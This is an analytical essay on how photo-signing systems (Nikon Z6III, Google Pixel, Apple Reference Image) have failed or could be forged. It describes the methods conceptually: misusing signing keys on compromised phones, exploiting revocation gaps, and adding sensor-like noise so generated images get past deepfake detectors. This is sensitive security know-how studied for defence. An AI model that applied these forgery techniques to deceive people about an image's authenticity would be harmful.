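Only the first two of the five claims were true. Nobody had altered the file since a genuine Z6III signed it. But the pixels had not come from that camera's sensor, so the signature did not show that the scene was real, and the recorded time was at best the time when the camera combined the images.

Nikon then emailed registered users to say that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, and that they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of provenance. Each owner had loaded a separate certificate, so Nikon could have revoked Horshack's alone. That would limit the damage from a stolen key, but it wouldn't have helped here because all the cameras with the new firmware had the same flaw. Nikon also couldn't set a date before which signatures were safe, as a maker sometimes can after a key theft, because the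 flaw had been there since the service began.

Horshack told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could to deal with the problem quickly. Hogan (2025), in *Content Inauthentication*, thought Nikon should also have had Horshack test the repair and look for other flaws under a confidentiality agreement. That seems sensible, given how quickly he found the first one.

### Why Nikon could not stop the forgeries alone

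Suspending the service prevented owners from obtaining new certificates but did not remove those already on cameras. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explained that a Z6III would remove its certificate only when it next connected to Nikon Imaging Cloud. An owner could keep signing by staying offline, and a forger had good reason to do so. The *New Setup Menu Item* section of Nikon's manual confirms that an unconnected camera will still display a revoked certificate as valid.

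C2PA's rules make the revocation check optional for validators, and PetaPixel reported that the available tools skipped it by default. With the check switched on, Horshack's pictures failed, as they should. Horshack asked the developers of C2PA's open-source checking program to make the check automatic. Nikon switched off its own online verification, but heise's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites still accepted the forgeries. Adobe's Inspect still accepted a Nikon-signed forgery when Golaszewski and colleagues tested it months later.

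Nikon could change its own cameras and website and have the certificates revoked, but it had no control over validators run by other organisations. A browser maker can soon protect most of its users from a bad certificate by updating its software to reject it, but C2PA has no equivalent way to update every newsroom tool and checking site.

heise judged that the actual harm was probably minor, because few people used Content Credentials and the full extent of the problem took weeks to emerge. That is a reasonable guess, though a successful forgery might never have come to light.

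A full repair requires new firmware that checks where the combined images come from, as heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* pointed out. Nikon gave no timetable for the repair but promised to announce when the service resumed. It had suspended the service after about nine days, and Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* reported on 25 August 2026 that the service was still disabled. As of early December, fifteen months into the suspension, Nikon does not appear to have announced a resumption.

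| Case | What failed | Claims that fell | Skill needed | Repair | Honest users' earlier photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canon, 2010 | Protection of secret keys | Genuine device, and with it the other four | Expert to copy a key, much less to reuse it | None for cameras already sold | Still passed, but so did forgeries |
| Nikon, 2011 | Protection of the private key | Genuine device, and with it the other four | Expert to copy the key, much less to reuse it | None offered | Still passed, but so did forgeries |
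| Leica name, 2023 | Validator's check of the issuer | Genuine device, as displayed to viewers; the rest lost their support | Hobbyist | Check issuers against a trust list | Signatures unaffected |
| Nikon Z6III, 2025 | Check on the origin of combined images | Real sensor, real scene, right time | Ordinary owner for a photograph, programmer for a generated image | Certificates revoked; firmware repair not announced | Lost their credentials |

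### Cameras with no reported failures

Other makers do not appear to have published reviews of similar functions in their own cameras, though they may have checked them privately. Any camera that combines or edits pictures before signing them needs to track where each one came from. heise urged the companies behind Content Credentials to examine each other's new firmware before release, even if this delayed a product. Sony's decision to open its verification service to individual photographers shows commercial confidence in the product but does not test its security.

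Outsiders who had their own reasons to examine the cameras made all four discoveries public. ElcomSoft sells forensic software and benefited from the publicity. Horshack owned two cameras of the right model and enjoyed experimenting with them. Nobody chose the cameras as a representative sample, so it is impossible to tell from these cases what share of signing cameras have serious flaws, or whether Nikon's are worse than others. Katalov warned that if a small company could copy Nikon's key, someone else might have done so earlier and kept quiet.

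How reassuring it is to hear nothing about a particular model depends on how hard people have looked. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a new signing camera has a flaw as serious as the Z6III's. If such a flaw has only a 20 percent chance of being found and published within a year, a year without reports lowers the probability that the camera is flawed to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7),

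or about 26 percent. If independent testers who would catch four such flaws in five examined the camera and found nothing, the probability would fall to about 8 percent.

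## Security failures found in phones that sign photographs

Phone makers start with an advantage over camera makers because phones already contain secure hardware for payments and screen locks and can report their own state by attestation. But phones also run software from many sources and are connected to the internet all day, so many more people look for flaws in them than in cameras. A flaw that lets a thief take over a phone can also let its owner forge signed photographs.

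### Google's design for the Pixel 10

The Pixel 10, which Google launched in 2025, adds Content Credentials to every JPEG photograph from its own camera app. Lynch and Hanna (2025) describe the design on Google's behalf in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*. The phone creates a pair of keys inside its secure element, the Titan M2 chip, and sends Google's certificate authority a certificate request with an attestation report. The authority can use the report to check that the phone is genuine, that it started up in a certified version of Android and how recent its security patches are. It can also check that the request came from the registered camera app and that the chip generated the private key.

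Each key signs only one photograph, because if a phone reused a key, anyone could match a picture that the owner posted under their real name with one they posted anonymously. The certificate authority doesn't ask for a user account, and Google says it keeps no record of internet addresses that could tie a certificate to a person.

The phone can also issue its own trusted timestamps. It keeps a clock in a secure area that Android cannot reach, sets it from a trusted source when online, and keeps it running offline as long as the phone has power. A photograph taken offline can therefore carry a timestamp that remains useful after the certificate expires. However, the same device signs the picture and certifies the time, so the timestamp lacks the independent confirmation that an ordinary timestamp authority provides.

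Google's camera app reached Assurance Level 2, the higher of C2PA's two levels, which requires keys in hardware and attestation. Google said a mobile app could reach that level only on Android. Apple had no equivalent, though PetaPixel's *Apple Seems to Be Making an iPhone Photo Authentication Feature* (2026) describes one in a test version of its iPhone software. In May 2026, Google announced it would extend signing to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10, according to Jetstream Blog's *Google Pixel 8, 9, and 10 to Add C2PA Content Credentials* (2026).

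Lynch and Hanna write that nobody can rely on a signed claim unless the camera app and the operating system are both sound, which means keeping both up to date with security patches.

### A compromised phone that passed attestation

On 25 August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated image with a valid signature from Google's camera app. A public validator presented it as an unedited photograph. He chose Google's phones because they had the strongest rating. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) also links to a video that YouTube had labelled "captured with a camera", although no camera had captured it.

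Buchanan had taken control of the phone's operating system while it was running. The phone still passed attestation, Google's certificate authority still issued certificates, and the secure element signed what he gave it. As with the Nikon Z6III, the device was genuine and the file was unchanged since signing, but the picture did not come from the sensor.

He says he tested a software attack on the Pixel 8a and 9a. He does not name the Pixel 10, but its attestation has the same limitation, so the argument should apply to it too. This is an inference from the design, not a test result.

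Attestation failed because of what it measures. Buchanan lists three things it reports: whether the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) is locked, whether the system carries the maker's verification keys, and which security update the phone is running. An owner who wants full control of a phone would normally unlock the bootloader and install a modified system. Unlocking erases the phone's data, attestation reports the unlocked bootloader, and Google refuses to issue certificates.

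If the owner instead exploits a flaw after the phone has started, the bootloader is still locked, the phone still started with the maker's system, and the date of the last update is unchanged. Every statement in the attestation report is therefore true, but the person reading it will wrongly conclude that the maker's software is still in control.

Checking a running system is much harder than checking one at startup. At startup, the phone can compare the system's files with hashes that the maker has approved. Once the system is running, its memory changes constantly, so it has no single correct hash. Vronicle asks for a second report after the picture is taken, but this would not help much against someone who controls the system throughout.

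### Why the chip signed the forgery

The Titan M2 worked as Google designed it to. Even with full control of Android, Buchanan could not copy the private key out of the chip, but he did not need to, because he could have the chip use the key for him.

A secure element signs a hash of the picture without receiving the picture itself, so it can't tell whether the hash came from a photograph or a generated image. The secure element relies on the operating system to stop other software from using the camera app's keys, so anyone who controls the operating system can pose as the camera app.

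| | Key extraction | Key misuse |
|---|---|---|
| What the forger has | A copy of the key | Control of a device that holds the key |
| Where the forger can sign | On any computer | Only through that device |
| Whether a stronger chip helps | Yes | No, if the chip still obeys the operating system |
| Whether a software update helps | Not once the forger has the copy | Yes, if it closes the flaw and the authority insists on it |
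| What the issuer has to revoke | Certificates for the copied key | Certificates on every forgery, if it can find them |

Google's Pixel phones sign each photograph with a different key, which makes a stolen key less useful. A thief could sign many files with it, but they would all carry the same certificate, which would be suspicious and easy to revoke.

Copying an attestation key would be more serious, because a forger could use it to make another device look genuine. This has happened on Android phones. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that some manufacturers or their suppliers used unencrypted attestation keys outside controlled testing. People could extract those keys and load them onto other devices, whose attestation reports then looked valid until Google revoked the keys. Google forbids unencrypted keys in products on sale, but it cannot fully automate the check, so it relies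 partly on audits and manufacturers' assurances.

Google has been replacing permanent factory keys with ones it issues remotely. The change is meant to tighten the chain of trust and make it easier to restore trust in a device after someone finds a vulnerability (Bires, 2022, *Upgrading Android Attestation*). Google's general guide to attestation, *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, tells developers to check every key in the chain against a revocation list.

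Neither measure addresses key misuse. Buchanan's phone had its own genuine attestation key, which nobody had leaked, so there was no leaked key to put on the list.

The privacy design also makes it harder to invalidate a forger's pictures. If someone recognises a forged picture, Google can revoke its certificate, but no two pictures share a key, so that certificate can't be used to find the forger's other work. Google could refuse new certificates to all phones with a known flaw. That would stop future forgeries through that flaw, but honest owners of those phones would also be refused certificates until a repair was ready.

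### Software flaws and hardware faults

Buchanan first took control of a phone with a hardware fault attack, which physically disturbs a device to cause an error the attacker can exploit. He had planned to write about this in detail, but by August other people had published software that let non-experts take over fully patched Pixels with very little effort and misuse their signing keys.

Google can fix a software flaw with an update and require phones to install it before they receive new certificates, but an update cannot change the chips in phones already sold. The attacker needs physical access to the phone, which a forger who owns it already has.

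Software can sometimes block the steps that follow a hardware fault, though. Buchanan's first approach worked in early tests on a Samsung A07, a cheap phone, until a Samsung update switched on an extra protection for the kernel, the core of the operating system. The same approach still worked on Pixels in August 2026. The Samsung test concerned control of the phone, not signed pictures, but it suggests that Google could make this kind of attack harder.

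Buchanan thinks such defences are possible in theory but not really in practice, and concludes that C2PA on Android "is broken, in a way that cannot be realistically patched". He is right that no update can make a Pixel's signature prove that the pixels came from the sensor. But updates might still make forgery difficult enough to be rare, a possibility the Samsung result leaves open.

### How well secure elements keep their keys

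The best-known recent evidence against secure elements is EUCLEAK, a side-channel attack that Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published in September 2024. Side-channel attacks use information that a chip leaks physically while it computes, for example through radio emissions. Roche recovered a private signing key from a security key, a small device people use to log in to accounts. The fault was in software that Infineon, a large chipmaker, supplied with its secure chips, and it had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level certification evaluations.

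Google's Titan M2 chip is certified at the highest Common Criteria level for resistance to attack. EUCLEAK shows that evaluators can miss a serious flaw even at that end of the scale, though Roche did not test the Titan M2 and the attack did not break the signature algorithm. Simpler mistakes occur too. In 2022, Google fixed a fault that had produced weak RSA keys on some phones, and the chipmaker Unisoc has confirmed a vulnerability in how its trusted execution environment made ECDSA signatures.

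*The Birthmark Standard* (Ryan, 2026) proposes a rival system for authenticating photographs. Its threat model assumes that compromising one camera's secure element costs more than $100,000, a figure Ryan did not measure. Roche's equipment cost roughly €11,000. That amount excludes the expert work of finding the flaw, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to treat $100,000 as a minimum.

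Even if the estimate is right, it is a cost per device, so a forger who signed 10,000 pictures with one compromised device would pay $10 per picture. The estimate is also for extracting secrets from the chip, which Buchanan's forgery did not require.

### How long a patched phone can be trusted

Attestation can tell Google that a phone has the latest update, but this is useful only if the update closes the flaws that forgers know about. By 25 August 2026, people were using a Linux kernel flaw to take over Pixels with all available patches. On 22 May, Cybersecurity Help's *Use-after-free in Linux kernel* (2026) had rated the flaw as low severity, listed no public exploit, and said that a local user could use it to disrupt a system. In July, the Linux news site Linuxiac reported that the flaw was 15 years old and could give a local user full control.

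The day before Buchanan's post, *Google Pixel August Update Fixes High-Severity Security Flaw* (Underhill, 2026) reported that Google's August update had fixed another high-severity flaw of the same general kind. Owners who installed the update met Google's requirement for current patches, but their phones could still sign forgeries.

Buchanan attributes the pace partly to large language models, which he says help people produce such attacks faster than Google can ship patches. In September, *Any Android App Can Shut Down the Phone* (Martin, 2026) described a flaw in a Pixel driver that let an app turn the phone off, but not take it over. By its own account, a company that sells AI security tools found the flaw in three hours without the source code, so keeping the code secret offered little protection.

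The number of repairs is also large. Google's quarterly Android update of 8 September fixed 180 flaws, 32 of them critical, according to 窓の杜's *Androidに四半期に一度の大規模セキュリティ更新* (2026). Google fixed 110 in its own Pixel phones that month, according to Kaspersky's *110 vulnerabilities fixed in Google Pixel devices* (2026). October's Android update fixed only 25, including a critical flaw that could give an attacker greater privileges (Arghire, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). These totals don't show how many flaws AI found, and most of the flaws would probably be no use to someone forging photographs.

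Phones from makers other than Google are also at risk. *Root из ничего* (Antipov, 2026) reported in September that a researcher had taken full control of flagship phones from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and OnePlus.

What a forger needs is one usable flaw at the right time. Suppose that flaws which permit key misuse become known to forgers at an average rate of λ a year, independently of one another, and that each remains usable for an average of *d* years. The chance that at least one is usable on a given day is

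1 − *e*<sup>−λ*d*</sup>.

If two such flaws were found each year and each was usable for 30 days, a fully updated phone would be open to forgery about 15 percent of the time. If AI raised the rate to eight a year and Google took just as long to respond, the share would rise to 48 percent. If Google also halved its response time, the share would fall to 28 percent. These rates are invented, but the risk would stay the same only if repair sped up as much as discovery.

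Google can also use the same AI tools to search its own code and fix old flaws before anyone else finds them. Over several years, that could leave forgers fewer flaws to exploit. But after finding a flaw, Google still has to test a patch, ship it and wait for owners to install it.

The manufacturer also has to take outsiders' reports seriously. Li-Yates (2026), in *justafewbugs*, says he sent Google 95 vulnerability reports over a year, and that more than a dozen flaws it had dismissed were still in the current Pixel software in late November. This is his side of a dispute that also involves payment, but anyone with the same software can check the technical claims.

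The period *d* ends when Google's authority stops issuing certificates to phones without the patch, not when Google releases it. If the authority cuts those phones off on the day of release, honest owners who haven't yet updated can't sign their pictures. If it gives owners a month to update, forgers can also keep using unpatched phones for that month. Lynch and Hanna say that the authority can check when a phone was last patched, but they don't give a cutoff.

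Pictures signed before the cutoff remain valid afterwards. A newsroom could distrust Pixel photographs taken while attackers were using a flaw, if it could rely on the photographs' timestamps. Their reliability depends on whether the phone's secure clock withstands an attacker who controls Android. In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, Buchanan (2026) says he has not tested the Pixel 10's own timestamps but is "highly sceptical" of them.

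### Google's response

Buchanan says he reported the problem to the relevant parties at least 90 days before publishing. On the day of his post, the "captured with a camera" label disappeared from his video, and he assumed somebody at Google had removed it by hand. He then linked to another video. Removing labels one at a time works only when forgers disclose their forgeries.

Neither Google nor C2PA appears to have published a reply to his findings. Google released its next Pixel update on 15 September, three weeks after the post (Li, 2026, *Android 17 QPR1 September update rolling out with 20 Pixel fixes*). It is unclear whether that update closed the flaw, but even a fix would not have changed what attestation measures.

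Google has continued to show Content Credentials in more places. It added them to its Messages app at the start of September, about a week after Buchanan's post. Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, points out that they show a file's history but do not establish whether a picture is real.

Google says it is working with C2PA on higher assurance levels that would move more of the protection into hardware. To prevent this kind of key misuse, a new level would have to stop the operating system from accessing the picture before the phone signs it, not just store the key more securely.

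### Whether many people would do this

Defenders of phone signatures replied to Buchanan on the forum Hacker News. One wrote that "very, very few users" would think of compromising their phone to make signed fakes. Another pointed out that many people who post generated pictures don't remove the visible watermark, and guessed that signing would defeat 99.9 percent of malicious users. On this view, a signature is like a door lock, which keeps most people out even though burglars can pick it, and courts and others with a lot at stake will know that a signature is not conclusive.

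This is a convincing description of casual forgers. Someone who wants to fool friends or collect a few thousand views will not risk breaking a phone, and would find it easier to photograph a screen. But posting the fake without a signature is easier still. Signing phones hinder casual forgers only if viewers are suspicious of unsigned pictures, and most genuine pictures are currently unsigned too.

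In some settings, people can insist on a signature. A commenter who described working with an advertising agency said the agency used Content Credentials as an audit trail, so that it could recover its money from a supplier who passed off generated work as photography. The signature does not have to be unforgeable for this purpose, because the agency knows who the supplier is, and a supplier who compromised a phone to fake a signature would find it hard to claim an innocent mistake.

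The main objection to the defenders' argument is that casual forgers could pay someone else to do the work. One skilled person could serve thousands of customers through a website that accepts pictures and has a compromised phone sign them. Nobody seems to have found such a service. In identity fraud, though, criminals have an obvious use for ready-made tools, and *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems* (Okunytė, 2026) describes one that presents fake pictures and video as a live camera feed. If C2PA's supporters succeed in making signatures valuable enough to pay for, a signing service will probably appear.

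Google could limit how many certificates it issues to one phone. That would hinder a busy signing service, which might need thousands a day, but it wouldn't stop a forger who needs only one picture.

Forgers with funding usually need only a few flaws. According to Buchanan, any moderately well-funded organization, such as a government or a company that extracts data from phones for the police, can build up a stock of undisclosed flaws, and some do. Patches don't reliably stop these attackers, because Google can't deliberately fix a flaw it doesn't know about. The cost of one attack is also small compared with the value of a picture that could move a share price or discredit a candidate.

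Raising the cost of forgery may make a successful fake more valuable to these forgers. Several commenters argued that people who have seen the label be right thousands of times will believe it the one time somebody has paid to make it wrong. The label's defenders expect careful institutions not to trust it blindly, and some won't, but a false picture can do its damage before any of them has examined it.

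Using an undisclosed flaw to forge photographs also carries an unusually low risk that someone will discover the flaw. A spy agency that breaks into a journalist's phone takes a greater risk, because the journalist may give the phone to an expert who works out what happened and tells Google. A forger attacks their own phone, which they never have to let anyone examine, and the published picture need not contain any trace of the attack.

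## Designs that sign the image inside the sensor

Buchanan's forgeries passed as Pixel photographs because the phone signs a picture only after its software has handled it. If the sensor signs its own readings before they leave the chip, neither the operating system nor a device wired into the connection from the sensor can substitute another picture without invalidating the signature. Apple introduced phones with such a sensor in September 2026, and researchers at ETH Zurich have a prototype.

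Software must still develop the raw readings into a picture, and a forger who controls that software can change what the picture shows.

### Why signed readings are not enough

Let *R* be the raw readings and *s* = Sign(sensor key, H(*R*)) the sensor's signature. The viewer sees a developed picture, *J* = D(*R*), where D is all the processing. The hash of *J* differs from the hash of *R*, so *s* cannot be used to check *J*.

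D is not a neutral conversion either, because two of the three colour values at every point in *J* are estimates. Phones usually also merge several exposures into one picture.

The photographer could publish *R* with its signature and let viewers develop it themselves, but different programs would produce different pictures. Apple also warns, in a passage that a reader posted on Schneier's blog, that an undeveloped file can reveal the phone's serial number and parts of the scene outside the chosen zoom. If the phone develops *R* and signs *J*, it reopens the gap that Buchanan used. The remaining option is to develop *R* somewhere the forger does not control. *Signing Right Away* proposed doing this in an isolated part of the phone's processor, and Apple chose to do it on its own servers.

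A signing sensor does not protect against false signals that enter before it signs. If interference changes the readings inside the chip, the sensor will sign the changed readings. The signature will fail if interference damages the data on the link, as in the tests by Jiang and colleagues that produced purple stripes. This doesn't help a forger, though it could leave an honest photographer without a valid signature.

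### How Apple Reference Image works

Apple Reference Image is an optional mode on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max. Apple (2026) published an account of the design on 15 September. Nearly everything known about how it works comes from Apple, directly or through people it briefed, so the steps below are Apple's description, not test results.

Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that each sensor generates its own pair of keys on the production line and never releases the private one. Apple certifies the public key. It also records which sensor belongs with which security chip, so a sensor moved to another phone should fail the check.

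When the photographer selects Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a restricted state. Its internal software can no longer change the readings, and it does no colour estimation, tone adjustment or compression. The sensor signs the pixel data immediately after capture, together with the metadata it produces itself.

Some metadata, such as focal length and digital zoom, comes from elsewhere in the phone, and the Secure Enclave, the iPhone's security chip, signs it separately. Apple says this metadata cannot alter the pixel values. A false zoom value might change how the picture is cropped, but a photographer can already do that by zooming.

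The phone also attaches evidence of the earliest and latest times it could have taken the picture. The resulting file, which Apple calls a secure digital negative, stays on the phone until the photographer chooses to develop it.

The phone uploads the negative for development to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed to process users' data without letting its own staff see it. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the servers check the signatures of the sensor and the Secure Enclave, confirm that both parts belong to the same iPhone, and produce a JPEG. Apple's signing service then signs the JPEG.

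Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, whichever phone took it. The signature combines two algorithms, RSA-3072 and ML-DSA-87, and if viewers' software requires both, a forger has to break both. ML-DSA-87 is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, which none of the three algorithm families allowed by C2PA can resist.

The photographer gets an ordinary picture, which they can edit, and a reference image to compare it with. According to Gregory, the phone moves the negative to its deleted photographs after development and erases it 30 days later unless the owner recovers it. An owner who expects a dispute has a reason to keep the negative, although handing it over could reveal the phone's serial number.

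| Step | Claim it supports | What the viewer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Factory certification and pairing | Genuine device | Apple's records, and the secrecy of each sensor's key |
| Restart in restricted mode | Real sensor | Apple's sensor design |
| Signing of pixels in the sensor | Real sensor | The secrecy of the sensor's key |
| Signing of other metadata | None of the five directly; it protects the description of the shot | The Secure Enclave |
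| Lower and upper time bounds | Right time | Apple's timestamp service |
| Development in Private Cloud Compute | Carries the real-sensor claim over to the viewable picture | Apple's servers and their software |
| Common signature | Unchanged file | Apple's signing service and its key |
| Revocation | Withdraws support from pictures found to be false | Apple's ability to detect fraud, and its judgement |

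No step supports the claim that the scene was real. In its launch announcement, Apple (2026) accurately described the reference image as confirming "what the sensor saw at the moment of capture", but that description applies equally to a photograph of a screen.

### Two limits on the capture time

The phone regularly asks Apple's timestamp service for a signed token containing the current time, and keeps the latest one. When the photographer presses the shutter, the sensor signs the token along with the pixels. Nobody could have known the token before the service issued it at time *t*₀, so the sensor must have signed after *t*₀. The phone then obtains a second timestamp, issued at *t*₁, for the finished data. If the capture time is *t*,

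*t*₀ ≤ *t* ≤ *t*₁.

Golaszewski and colleagues proposed much the same arrangement for C2PA. A forger can replace a C2PA timestamp, but replacing Apple's first token would break the sensor's signature.

Apple says that phones receive a new token every 15 minutes on average, depending on the network. If a phone receives one at 13:58, takes a picture at 14:07 and gets its second timestamp at 14:08, the capture time is known to within ten minutes. If the phone loses its connection at 09:00 and regains it at 18:00, the capture time of a picture taken in between is known only to within nine hours.

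A forger who controlled the phone could keep an old token or delay the second request. Either would widen the range, but the true time would still lie inside it, as long as Apple's timestamp service issued accurate timestamps. Viewers therefore need to see both limits, because an app that displayed only the earlier one could make a picture look much older than it is.

Apple justifies its scheme partly by arguing that earlier systems got the time from the phone's operating system. That was a fair criticism of many cameras, but Google says the Pixel 10 keeps its clock where Android cannot reach it.

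### What Apple asks viewers to trust

Apple's signature replaces the sensor's in the published picture, so a viewer relies on Apple's statement that its servers checked the sensor. On a camera with its own certificate, a stolen key exposes one device. But if someone stole the key of Apple's signing service, or tricked or compelled the service into signing an unchecked picture, the result would look the same as a genuine photograph from any iPhone 18 Pro.

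Apple accepts this concentration of trust in return for anonymity. Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, quotes Apple's view that photographers in conflict zones should not have to identify themselves to prove an image is authentic. Apple also says it aims to prevent outside observers from telling whether two pictures came from the same device. A reader cited this aim to correct Schneier's statement that the system could verify that several pictures came from the same iPhone.

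Apple's revocation service keeps a private record linking each photograph's identifier to a sensor, though Apple says the service never has access to the image. Photographers therefore have less protection from a government that can put pressure on Apple than from the public. Google reached a similar goal without a common signature by giving every Pixel photograph its own key. Apple's complaint that other systems require a photographer or institution to vouch for a picture thus doesn't apply to all of them.

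In response to doubts about its servers, Apple says outside experts can examine the software to verify that development does not alter a negative (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Apple Reference Image*). Before sending anything, the phone also checks that the server is running software listed in a public log.

flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a post on a critic's blog about Private Cloud Compute in general, objects that outsiders cannot rebuild the running program from the published source code. They therefore can't confirm that the two match. This is a real limit, but it doesn't make inspection useless, because researchers can study the compiled program directly. It takes longer, and they are more likely to miss something.

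Apple also publishes an outside auditor's report on the system that prepares the servers (Apple, 2026). The report covers security, confidentiality and correct processing for the year to 30 April 2026, which ended before Reference Image launched. Such an audit examines an organisation's controls and does not replace a search for flaws in the code.

### The Private Cloud Compute flaw

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, published on 31 July 2026, describes a flaw that a researcher found in the software that starts up a Private Cloud Compute server. The flaw let an attacker write files with full privileges before the server's normal protections were running. Apple paid the researcher $150,000.

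If a server altered a picture after checking the sensor's signature, Apple's signing service might sign the altered version, and the published file would contain no sign of the change. The flaw would have allowed this only if the planted files could change the software that later develops pictures and the phone's check of the server still passed.

The demonstration did not go that far. The researcher sent the server's activity data to an outside computer, which is a breach of confidentiality, and worked in a test environment that Apple provides, using genuine server software. The attacker also had to supply the server's start-up configuration. A photographer who uploads a negative cannot do this, but an insider at Apple, or someone who had already broken into its systems, might be able to. The work predates Reference Image, so it does not discredit any particular picture, but it is a reason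 to doubt Apple's statement that the processing environment "cannot be subverted even in the case of device compromise", which leaves no room for flaws in the servers themselves.

### Revocation and the private fraud score

Sam Gregory has worked on trustworthy photographs and video for about fifteen years at WITNESS, a human rights organisation, and helped write C2PA's guidance on possible harms. Apple briefed him before the launch. He considers Apple's capture method the most reliable yet for showing that a photograph reflects reality, and he credits the company with separating trust in an image from the photographer's identity and with planning for failure. His judgement of the design is informed, but he does not report testing it.

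As a second defence in case the first fails, Apple runs an AI model to score how well the raw data matches the physical characteristics that Apple's sensors should produce. It also keeps a running score for each sensor. Apple can revoke a single photograph, or all of a camera's pictures if they drift too far from what it expects.

A running score can detect deviations that ordinary variation hides in a single picture. Suppose forged data score on average 0.3 standard deviations away from genuine data. The average score of *n* independent pictures varies only 1/√*n* as much as the score of one picture, so after 100 pictures the difference is 0.3 × √100 = 3 standard deviations of the average, which is hard to explain as chance. A running score would quickly expose a website that signed fakes for thousands of customers through one phone, but probably not a forger who needed only one picture.

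Apple does not disclose how the model works. Gregory finds that defensible, because publishing the details would help forgers design around the model. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring how often the model is wrong. If a million photographers used the mode and the running score wrongly rejected one sensor in 100,000, ten of them could lose every reference image they had taken. A reader of Schneier's blog worried that someone could deliberately compromise a journalist's phone to get all the journalist's evidence invalidated.

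Apple's revocation check protects viewers' privacy better than C2PA's does. Devices compare pictures with lists they have already downloaded, so they don't reveal which picture someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues recommended downloaded lists to C2PA for the same reason. Apple also controls the sensor, the signing service and the main viewing software, so it can act on a revocation in a way that Nikon could not. But this also makes viewers depend on one company. Apple lets other developers display reference images in their apps, but its announcement mentions only its own operating systems.

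Gregory considers recapture the unanswered question. Apple's technical account does not specify whether the fraud model looks for photographs of screens, although specialist capture apps have done so for some time. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers discussing the launch raised the same objection.

### Tests and breaks since the launch

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of Reference Image or a way to forge a reference image. The mode has been out for less than three months, so this is weak reassurance. Horshack found Nikon's flaw within days of release, but ElcomSoft announced its copies of Canon's keys eight years after Canon's first kit went on sale. Fewer people can also experiment with Apple's mode, because it was unavailable in China at launch and restricted in the European Union. MacRumors'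 *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reported that owners there could develop and view reference images but not take them.

However, outsiders have broken into the phone itself. In October, the hacking team Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of the iPhone 18 Pro at a security conference in Paris. A jailbreak gives someone more control of the operating system than Apple allows. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) called it the first untethered jailbreak (one that survives a restart) for current Apple hardware since iOS 9. MacRumors' *iPhone Jailbreak Gets Past Lockdown Mode and Survives an Update* (2026) reported in November that Calif had also jailbroken the phone with Apple's strictest security setting on, and that the jailbreak appeared to survive a system update.

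Controlling the operating system was enough to forge a signed photograph on a Pixel. Apple claims that this is not enough on an iPhone 18 Pro, because the sensor signs the data before the operating system receives it. Calif's work makes it possible to test this claim, but the team does not appear to have tried to forge a reference image. The design gives good reason to expect that the simple attack would fail. A jailbroken phone could still show a false "verified" message to anyone looking at its screen, so viewers should check a picture on a device they trust.

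Apple's assurance is also the only evidence that the sensor's key stays secret. EUCLEAK showed that evaluators can miss a serious flaw even in chips built to protect keys, and an image sensor has to protect a key while also capturing images.

### What sensor noise can add

If someone copied a sensor's key, they could sign any data they liked. Apple would then have to tell false data from real readings by their physical characteristics, such as noise. Apple has not disclosed whether its model uses noise.

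Light arrives in separate photons, so the number that reach a cell varies by chance from one exposure to the next. If a cell collects 100 photons on average, the typical variation is 10. If it collects 10,000, the variation is 100, which is larger in absolute terms but smaller as a proportion. The sensor's electronics add further noise that doesn't depend on brightness. For an average reading μ, the variance is therefore approximately

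σ² = *g*μ + *r*²,

where *g* depends on the amplification and *r* is the electronic noise. Data whose noise does not grow with brightness in this way probably did not come straight from a sensor.

A second kind of noise can identify an individual sensor. Differences in manufacture make some cells slightly more sensitive than their neighbours, and this pattern stays nearly the same from picture to picture. An examiner can average the noise in many photographs from one camera until the random part cancels out and the fixed pattern remains, then calculate how closely the noise in a disputed picture correlates with that pattern. Heavy processing on a phone can weaken the pattern, so it may be easier to find in unprocessed readings.

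Both checks concern the sensor and not the scene. A photograph of a screen has the right noise because a real sensor took it.

Forgers can also imitate noise. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ISPCloak*, argue that generated pictures lack the relation between noise and brightness because generators learn from finished pictures. They reduced the generator's traces in each fake, converted it into simulated sensor readings, added camera-like noise and turned the readings back into a picture. They tested the results on four deepfake detectors. The table gives the percentage that evaded detection.

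| Detector | Fully generated pictures (GenImage) | Fakes from varied sources (WildFake) | Altered faces (FaceForensics++) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 86.59 | 97.05 | 82.60 |
| SAFE | 81.54 | 99.74 | 95.60 |
| C2P-CLIP | 81.20 | 75.09 | 64.50 |
| LGrad | 59.10 | 54.86 | 87.70 |

The process takes 32 seconds for 1,000 pictures. Noise was responsible for only part of the success. When the researchers left it out but kept the other steps, 39 percent of the fakes in the first collection still got past SAFE.

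Zhao and colleagues' results don't establish their claim that the noise they add is indistinguishable from a real camera's. None of the four detectors was designed to measure sensor noise. Making the brightness-dependent part of the noise much weaker or stronger did not reduce the success rate against SAFE, which suggests that this detector was not checking how noise varies with brightness.

They also did not test Apple's system. They produced finished pictures, whereas Apple's model examines raw data that must already carry a valid sensor signature. Their noise is generic, which they count as an advantage because it works across camera models, but it would not contain the fixed pattern of one particular sensor.

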